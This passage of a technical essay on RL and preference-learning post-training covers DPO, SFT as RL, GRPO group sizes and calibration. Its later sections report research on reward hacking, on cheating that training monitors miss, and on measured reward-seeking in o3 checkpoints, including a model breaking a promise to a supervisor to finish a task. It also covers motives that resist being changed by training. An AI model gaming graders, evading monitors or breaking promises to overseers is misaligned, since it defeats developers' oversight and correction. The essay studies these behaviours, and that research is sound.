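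| Task | DPO | Online DPO, starting from the DPO model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries (win rate) | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Two-word summaries (win rate) | 21.9% | 23.2% |
| ROUGE-L reward (score) | 0.354 | 0.352 |

RL's advantage almost disappeared, as predicted. But both tests changed more than the gap. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the two-word summaries, and there are fewer ways to improve a two-word answer. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model could not see the reference summaries and may have learned the reward badly. If it did, RL would have failed under almost any explanation of its advantage.

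The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage will vanish with unlimited data, because enough comparisons would determine the policy everywhere. In the 2025 version of the paper, training on different fractions of the dataset left a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points. Swamy and colleagues take this to mean that the full dataset is still far too small to determine the policy, so the prediction remains untested.

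A related effect appears when a language model creates the training problems. *ReSyn* (2026) reports that accuracy rose faster during RL when the model wrote rules for checking solutions than when it supplied the answers, which could be wrong. But the gap between verifying and generating varies between tasks. Checking the capital of France takes much the same knowledge as naming it. In experiments with synthetic facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found a robust gap only within a certain range of exposure to the data, and it mentions other tasks on which models seemed better at generating than at verifying.

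### Judging without being able to write

DPO's implied rewards usually judge answers less accurately than an ordinary reward model. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to the harder task of learning a generator, but Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute that explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They prove that a model can learn to judge answers through its own probabilities without learning to generate correct ones. Its implied reward can score every correct answer at least δ higher than every wrong one while the total probability of correct answers grows by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so if correct answers started with a total probability of one in a trillion, the model would still almost never produce one.

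One experiment tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are much easier to check than to find. A one-billion-parameter Pythia model trained in the style of DPO never generated a correct route, even though it told correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model.

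Razin and colleagues instead blame the implied reward's reliance on particular tokens. Raising the probability of one answer can leave the probability of a paraphrase unchanged or lower it. In tests with six language models, implied rewards did worse than ordinary reward models on paraphrased and translated answers, but about as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

These results undermine the claim that judging answers through a policy is hard because the policy must learn to write them. They are compatible with the idea that RL searches a narrower set of policies. A model that recognises Hamiltonian cycles but can't produce them is still a poor policy, and turning its judgement into good answers takes some kind of search. RL could provide that search only if the model sometimes sampled a correct cycle.

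### When RLHF beats DPO and when it loses

The equivalence proof assumes that the network can represent whatever it needs to. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption but still assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation. It measures each policy by its true expected reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
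|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO does at least as well |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF does at least as well | Either can win |

When only the policy is restricted, RLHF still learns the true reward and then finds the best policy the network can represent. DPO uses the network's limited capacity to predict comparisons, and the policy that predicts them best may not earn the most reward. When only the reward model is restricted, RLHF optimises the wrong target, which DPO avoids because it doesn't fit a separate reward model. If both are restricted in exactly the same way, RLHF and ordinary DPO again perform equally well, but DPO can outperform both if it trains on new comparisons of samples from the current policy.

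When data is limited, DPO can be less accurate than a reward model even if both networks are adequate. Shi, Song and colleagues built a task with two-token answers, in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. A reward model can use this, so its squared error shrinks in proportion to k log d / n, where n is the number of comparisons. DPO's error shrinks only as d/n, because the probability of the first token must also account for the value of the second, which can depend on all d features. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, and ignoring constants, the error is about 69/n for the reward model and 1,000/n for DPO.

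Achieving the faster rate requires searching over subsets of features, which is impractical when there are many features. An efficient method is only guaranteed a rate of √(k log d / n). The proof that DPO cannot beat d/n applies once n is around d² or more, and with that many comparisons the efficient method's guarantee is weaker than DPO's. The theorem therefore shows an advantage in principle, but not for a practical algorithm.

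Experiments with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, matched the predictions. RLHF outperformed DPO when the reward model was perfect and the first half of the policy was frozen. DPO did better when the whole policy was trainable but the reward model could train only its last block and output layer. Ordinary reward models also learned more than DPO's implied rewards did from small datasets of 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons.

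### Filtered fine-tuning is reinforcement learning

DPO avoids a separate reward model, while online DPO brings one back but keeps a supervised loss. SFT and RL also overlap. With rewards of 1 and 0, an SFT step on a model's own correct answers to a prompt follows, on average, the policy gradient divided by the success rate p. If training pools the correct answers to many prompts, each prompt contributes in proportion to p, which cancels the division and leaves the policy gradient, up to the step size. If training keeps the same number of correct answers for every prompt, hard prompts count for more. Relative to the policy gradient, a prompt with a 1% success rate then gets fifty times as much weight as one with a 50% success rate.

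The second version maximises the average of log p instead of p, since ∇log p = ∇p/p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that ordinary RL does not maximise the likelihood of correct answers.

The match with the policy gradient holds only while the samples come from the current policy. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that with sparse rewards, SFT on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the RL objective. One way to derive such a bound starts with the ratio w = π(y)/π₀(y) for answers sampled from the original model. The new policy's expected reward is the average of w·r, where r is the reward. Since w is never less than 1 + log w, the average of r(1 + log w) is a lower bound, and maximising it is the same as SFT on the correct answers. The bound is exact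 when w = 1, but when w = 10 it counts a correct answer as 3.3 instead of 10. Drawing new samples from the current policy resets w to 1.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) lists STaR, ReST and ReST-EM as methods that fine-tune a model on its own filtered answers. According to *Agent Q* (2024), these methods have often performed somewhat worse than standard RL, particularly in reasoning. They learn nothing from wrong answers, and many sample only once per round. But in Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry experiment, training only on fresh correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO.

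*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) shows that SFT on an outside answer y* can also be written as RL. Although y* doesn't come from the model, the SFT gradient can be rewritten as an average over the model's own samples. It then equals a policy gradient with a reward of 1/π(y*) for exactly that answer and 0 for every other, where π(y*) is the probability the model gives y*. If that probability is one in a billion, the implied reward is a billion, while an equally good paraphrase gets a reward of 0.

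When an objective is hard to demonstrate, training on a fixed set of answers from elsewhere fails because those answers cannot reflect what the model knows or which mistakes it makes. The supervised loss is not the cause, since a developer can use it to teach a model when to say "I don't know", provided that the labels come from testing that model's own answers.

### When ordinary SFT is enough

Training on a fixed set of answers from outside the model works very well on some tasks. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built synthetic problems about failed AI training runs. The model reads the settings and logs, then names the fault, calculates some quantities and corrects the settings. A program gives partial credit for each part. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,200 problems, using SFT on perfect answers, GRPO,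 or both in sequence.

| Training | Hard problems | Held-out variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| GRPO only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |

On the hard problems in the main test, GRPO after SFT added 0.22 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. On the held-out variants it added 0.33 points, and the interval just excluded zero. One likely reason is that the remaining errors were consistent. On 95 of the 160 hard problems that the SFT model had not mastered, all three of its sampled answers got the same score, and a group of equal scores gives GRPO no training signal.

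The experiment is better evidence about SFT than about the limits of RL. GRPO ran for only 60 steps at a low learning rate, and the same schedule barely improved the untrained model either, although that model had far more room to improve. Sagtani and Garg also acknowledge that using perfect demonstrations, one small model and one kind of problem limits what they can conclude.

Their task met several conditions that favour SFT, including plentiful demonstrations covering 30 types of problem. Quantity and variety also mattered in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, where SFT overtook RL at pass@32 only when it had about 23 solutions per problem. But a high score straight after SFT can be misleading if RL is to follow. Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found that SFT on short examples may give better scores at first but often leads to worse results after RL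 than SFT on examples of varied length.

The demonstrations should also be close to what the student would write. Short structured answers leave little room for a style that differs from the student's, so the student has less to unlearn. For longer answers, developers can choose a teacher from the same model family or rewrite an expert's answers in wording to which the student assigns a higher probability, which reduced forgetting in Karan and colleagues' experiments.

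Finally, the demonstrations must express the whole objective. In Sagtani and Garg's problems, the prompt contained the evidence needed for the answer, so the same label was right for any model. The scoring program checked the same fields that the demonstrations filled in, so a model that copied the demonstrations perfectly would have earned full marks. But a model that perfectly copied a Reddit user's summary would only tie with the original.

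## What else reinforcement learning shifts, and what it leaves in place

Developers design a reward with one purpose in mind, but RL acts on whole answers, so it also changes anything else about an answer that varies with the reward. Let T be any trait that an answer either has or lacks, such as a polite tone, a particular method or an invented fact. Differentiating the tilted distribution shows how fast the share of answers with the trait, P(T), changes for each unit of 1/β:

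P(T) (1 − P(T)) × (mean reward with the trait − mean reward without it)

If 1% of answers have a trait and receive an average reward of 0.8, while the rest average 0.5, the trait's share initially grows by about 0.3 percentage points per unit. This happens even if the trait only accompanies the higher reward and doesn't cause it.

### Why rare correct answers disappear

Sharpening often comes with a fall in pass@k at large k. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, trace part of it to the small groups of answers that GRPO samples. A group changes the model only if it contains both right and wrong answers. Let μ be the success rate on a problem and τ the probability of a rare correct method. The chance that a group of N answers changes the model without including the rare method is

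(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

The first term is the chance that no answer uses the rare method. The other two remove the groups that are all right or all wrong. For a model that succeeds half the time and uses the rare method in 1% of its answers, the formula gives:

| Group size | Chance of an update that misses the rare method |
|---|---|
| 2 | 49% |
| 8 | 92% |
| 32 | 72% |
| 128 | 28% |

Groups of eight answers are common in practice, but eight is close to the worst size for this problem. Groups of two often provide no training signal because both answers get the same reward, and groups of 128 usually include the rare method.

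An update that doesn't sample the rare method also lowers its probability slightly. In the simplified model that Plyusov and colleagues analyse, updating on a group that contains the common correct method (49%) and a wrong answer (50%) raises the common method's score by 0.250 units and lowers the wrong answer's by 0.245. The rare method's score falls by 0.005, although it was never marked wrong. The total probability of correct answers can therefore grow while the probability of unsampled correct answers shrinks.

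Over a very long run, the rare method's occasional appearances would roughly make up for the misses, leaving only the ordinary policy gradient's drift towards common answers. But a real run visits each problem only a few times. If each visit samples eight answers, a method with a 1% probability has a 45% chance of never appearing in ten visits.

Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with several group sizes. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks and three others, which cover science knowledge, logic puzzles and following instructions.

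| Training | Maths pass@1 (%) | Maths pass@256 (%) | Other pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 70.5 | 70.7 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 67.3 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 55.9 |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 61.7 |
| Groups of 8, lower learning rate | 37.8 | 69.2 | 57.9 |
| Groups of 8, KL penalty | 37.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 | 63.3 |

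Groups of eight did worst at large k, as the calculation suggests, and the loss was larger outside mathematics than within it.

F-GRPO, the proposed remedy, multiplies a group's advantages by (1 − X/N)^γ, where X of the group's N answers are right. At γ = 0.5, a group with six right answers out of eight counts half as much, and a group with two right counts 87% as much. The model therefore learns less from problems for which it already has a dominant solution. Across nine combinations of model and RL algorithm, the weighting raised pass@256 in mathematics by an average of 3.9 points without lowering pass@1. It needs no extra samples.

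The weighting also makes the average update smaller, which could help by itself. When Plyusov and colleagues lowered GRPO's learning rate by a matching amount, they recovered 5.1 of the 6.2 points that F-GRPO added to mathematics pass@256, but only 2.0 of the 7.4 points on the other benchmarks. Smaller updates therefore explain most of the benefit in mathematics but much less of it elsewhere. Missed methods also cannot be the whole cause of the decline in pass@k. Pass@k still fell during GRPO training on mazes with exactly one correct path each, so the model must have stopped solving some mazes altogether.

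Another remedy is to reward variety within a single response. Puri and colleagues, whose model learned to list three diagnoses at once, also trained a model to write three programs for each problem. On average, 1.35 of the three worked, compared with 0.98 for three separate attempts by a model trained to write one program. The first program worked 49% of the time, compared with 29% for the single-program model. Asking the single-program model for three programs at once raised its rate to 35%, so most of the improvement came from the training.

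### Confidence and accuracy

Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities to match how often each answer is right. Suppose that, among questions the model cannot tell apart, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%, but the average pass/fail reward is highest when it always answers A. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1, average rewards of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B raise A's probability from 60% to 92%, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

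OpenAI reported in 2023 that the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers on multiple-choice exam questions closely matched its accuracy before post-training, but matched it much less well afterwards.

A model can also state its confidence in words, and that stated confidence may not match its output probabilities. Under a pass/fail reward, a right answer earns 1 whether the model adds "I'm 95% sure" or "I'm 50% sure", so the reward doesn't train the model to state its confidence accurately. If human raters prefer a confident tone, RLHF will train the model to use that tone in wrong answers too.

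A common measure of the problem sorts answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of answers. A model that always states 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.3. If it always stated 60% instead, its error would be zero, but users still couldn't tell which answers to trust.

Subtracting the squared error of the stated confidence from the reward removes the incentive to overstate that confidence. Puri and colleagues' results suggest that this reduces accuracy little, if at all. With the extra term, a single-answer model's accuracy rose from 50% to 55% on diagnoses, but fell from 19% to 17% on questions with missing evidence and from 29% to 27% on programming. The term did not also restore variety, as three separate attempts at a diagnosis gave different answers less often with it than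 without it.

### When the reward is wrong

If the reward has an error, RL can also select for answers that exploit it. Suppose 90% of a base model's answers are useless and earn 0, and 9.9% are good and earn 1. The remaining 0.1% exploit a flaw in the reward model and earn 2, although their true value is −1. The next table shows how the tilted distribution changes as β falls.

| β | KL from base model (nats) | Measured reward | True value | Exploiting answers |
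|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 3% |
| 0.25 | 2.67 | 1.22 | 0.26 | 32% |
| 0.1 | 6.86 | 2.00 | −0.99 | 99.6% |

The measured reward rises throughout, while the true value peaks and then collapses. Early on, good answers spread faster because there are more of them. Later, the exploit's higher score outweighs its rarity. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large reward model in place of human judges. As policies moved away from their starting point to score higher on smaller reward models, their scores from the large model first rose and then fell.

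Models also find ways to fool automatic checks, a form of cheating called reward hacking. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that developers' own documents describe reward hacking in recent frontier models, and that it has become more sophisticated and varied as models have improved.

Developers can run a monitor during training and penalise the cheating it detects, but training can still reinforce the cheating it misses, especially on hard problems. Suppose 0.01% of a model's attempts cheat undetected. On a problem that the model solves honestly 10% of the time, conditioning on reward leaves undetected cheating at about 0.1% of answers. On a problem it never solves honestly, only the undetected cheating attempts are rewarded, so the same conditioning raises them to 100% of answers.

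Hu and colleagues propose GRAFT, which confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a designated set of parameters that developers delete after training, instead of penalising the cheating. In their experiments, this could also prevent cheating that the monitor had missed, presumably because different ways of cheating share some of the same internal mechanisms. They have tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

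### Following the grader

A model can earn reward by doing what its developers intended or by working out what the grader will reward. When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both approaches produce the same answers and earn the same reward, so training can't separate them. The second approach earns more when the grader is wrong. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this second approach reward-seeking and measure how far a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader's preferences.

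They could not simply state those preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise a test and act accordingly. Instead they fine-tuned the model on invented documents, written like news articles, textbooks and academic papers, which described the preferences as fact. One copy of the model read that the grader prefers a certain feature and that another authority prefers its opposite. A second copy read the reverse. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the measure as

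grader gap = rate of the feature when the grader prefers it − rate when the other authority prefers it

The gap would be 1 for a model that always followed the grader's preference, −1 for one that always followed the other authority's, and 0 for one whose choices depended on neither. Frequent mentions of a feature in the documents might make a model use it more, regardless of who prefers it. The comparison helps control for this because the documents given to both copies cover both options.

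Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that trained capabilities and included no safety training. They began with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader gap, averaged over 14 programming tests, grew from early to late checkpoints, although the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Gaps between authorities other than the grader, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints were not just absorbing the documents more readily.

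Another test put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then complete its task only by using that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference, so the late checkpoint mostly followed the grader's preference over its developer's. But the late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so they did not create the promise-breaking. Reading that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour.

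To check the measure, the team applied it to models whose tendencies they knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to cheat on tests. Its average gap on one style feature was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. A similarly trained Kimi K2.5 had not learned cheating as thoroughly, and its gap changed far less. Three more models, each trained to flatter one authority, had their largest gaps in favour of that authority on a set of short programming tasks.

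The rise over training comes from a single RL run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and the two RL runs may differ in length, tasks and graders, but it is evidence that RLVR does not always make a model follow its grader.

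### Which strategies spread

The variety of training tasks may help to explain such differences. Suppose each kind of task has its own trick, which a model uses in 10% of its attempts at the start. In 0.1% of attempts on any task, the model works out what the grader rewards and does that. Both approaches always succeed. A trick gains strength only when its own kind of task comes up, but the general strategy gains strength on every task. With n equally common kinds of task, the policy gradient therefore favours the general strategy if

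its probability > the trick's probability / n

which here requires more than 100 kinds. Near that threshold, the outcome changes sharply. Solving the equations up to a success rate of 90%, the general strategy ends at about 0.2% of attempts with 50 kinds of task and about 85% with 200. If it had started half as common, it would have needed twice as many kinds.

*Physics of RL* reports the same relationship in a more developed toy model. In this model, reward-seeking comes to dominate if training is varied enough, however rare it is at the start. If initial rarity and training variety are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary beyond which reward-seeking dominates is roughly a straight line. Such models leave out a great deal, including that a real network can transfer a trick from one task to a similar one, and that reasoning about the grader may fail or use up tokens.

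*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to replace such arguments with measurements. Its framework, trait selection decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team tested it on several RL pipelines. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. Developers usually add variety to prevent narrow tricks, but doing so could also make reward-seeking more common.

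Motives other than reward-seeking could also spread this way. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take several similar motives just as seriously. A classic reward-seeker wants a high score in the current episode. A model that wanted its present behaviour to survive training would often give the same answers and earn the same reward. The two could behave very differently after training, so developers can't be sure from the reward which one they have.

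Good traits can also generalize. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that RL on realistic scenarios that reward traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction improved results on several alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results with an open 20-billion-parameter model after only 100 steps of GRPO. The trained model was also more resistant to prompts that pressed it to adopt a harmful persona. The effects were much weaker on other models, which Samyani and Jozdien attribute mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

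### Dispositions that come from pretraining

When several motives earn the same reward, which one RL strengthens most depends largely on the starting model. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which RL strengthens whatever tendencies are already common. Plain policy gradient also drifts towards the more common of two equally rewarded answers. For example, a model might start by following its developers' intentions in 30% of attempts and tracking the grader in 10%, with both succeeding. By the time its success rate reaches 99%, those shares are about 95% and 4%. Swapping the starting shares would swap the results. Geodesic therefore focuses on a model's state just before heavy RL, after pretraining and any early SFT.

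According to Anthropic's persona selection model, published in 2026, a network that learns to predict human text must learn to imitate many kinds of character, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, a model's character comes mostly from pretraining, like its factual knowledge. This would explain why a modest amount of post-training can produce consistent behaviour on prompts unlike any used in that training.

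One objection is that long RL may build tendencies that no character in the pretraining text had. The o3 checkpoints shared the same pretraining, yet the later ones sided with the grader more, so RL must at least have changed which tendencies prevailed. A defender of the account could reply that the text includes plenty of stories and papers about machines that game their rewards. But then almost any behaviour would match some character, and the account would predict little.

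Changing the pretraining text gives a better test. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained language models with different amounts of writing about AI systems that behave well or badly. More text of either kind shifted the models' own choices toward the behavior it described. Post-training weakened these differences but did not remove them. The models had about seven billion parameters, and frontier models go through far more RL. Whether that RL would erase or amplify the differences is uncertain, since the rich-get-richer effect applies only while the competing tendencies earn about the same reward.

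Pretraining also gives a model knowledge that its developers would prefer it not to have. RL that rewards refusals changes how the model responds to a dangerous request, but the facts needed to answer it can stay in the weights, as the toxic vectors did in GPT-2. Further training can bring suppressed behaviour back, so developers who want to be sure a model lacks such knowledge have good reason to keep it out of the pretraining data.
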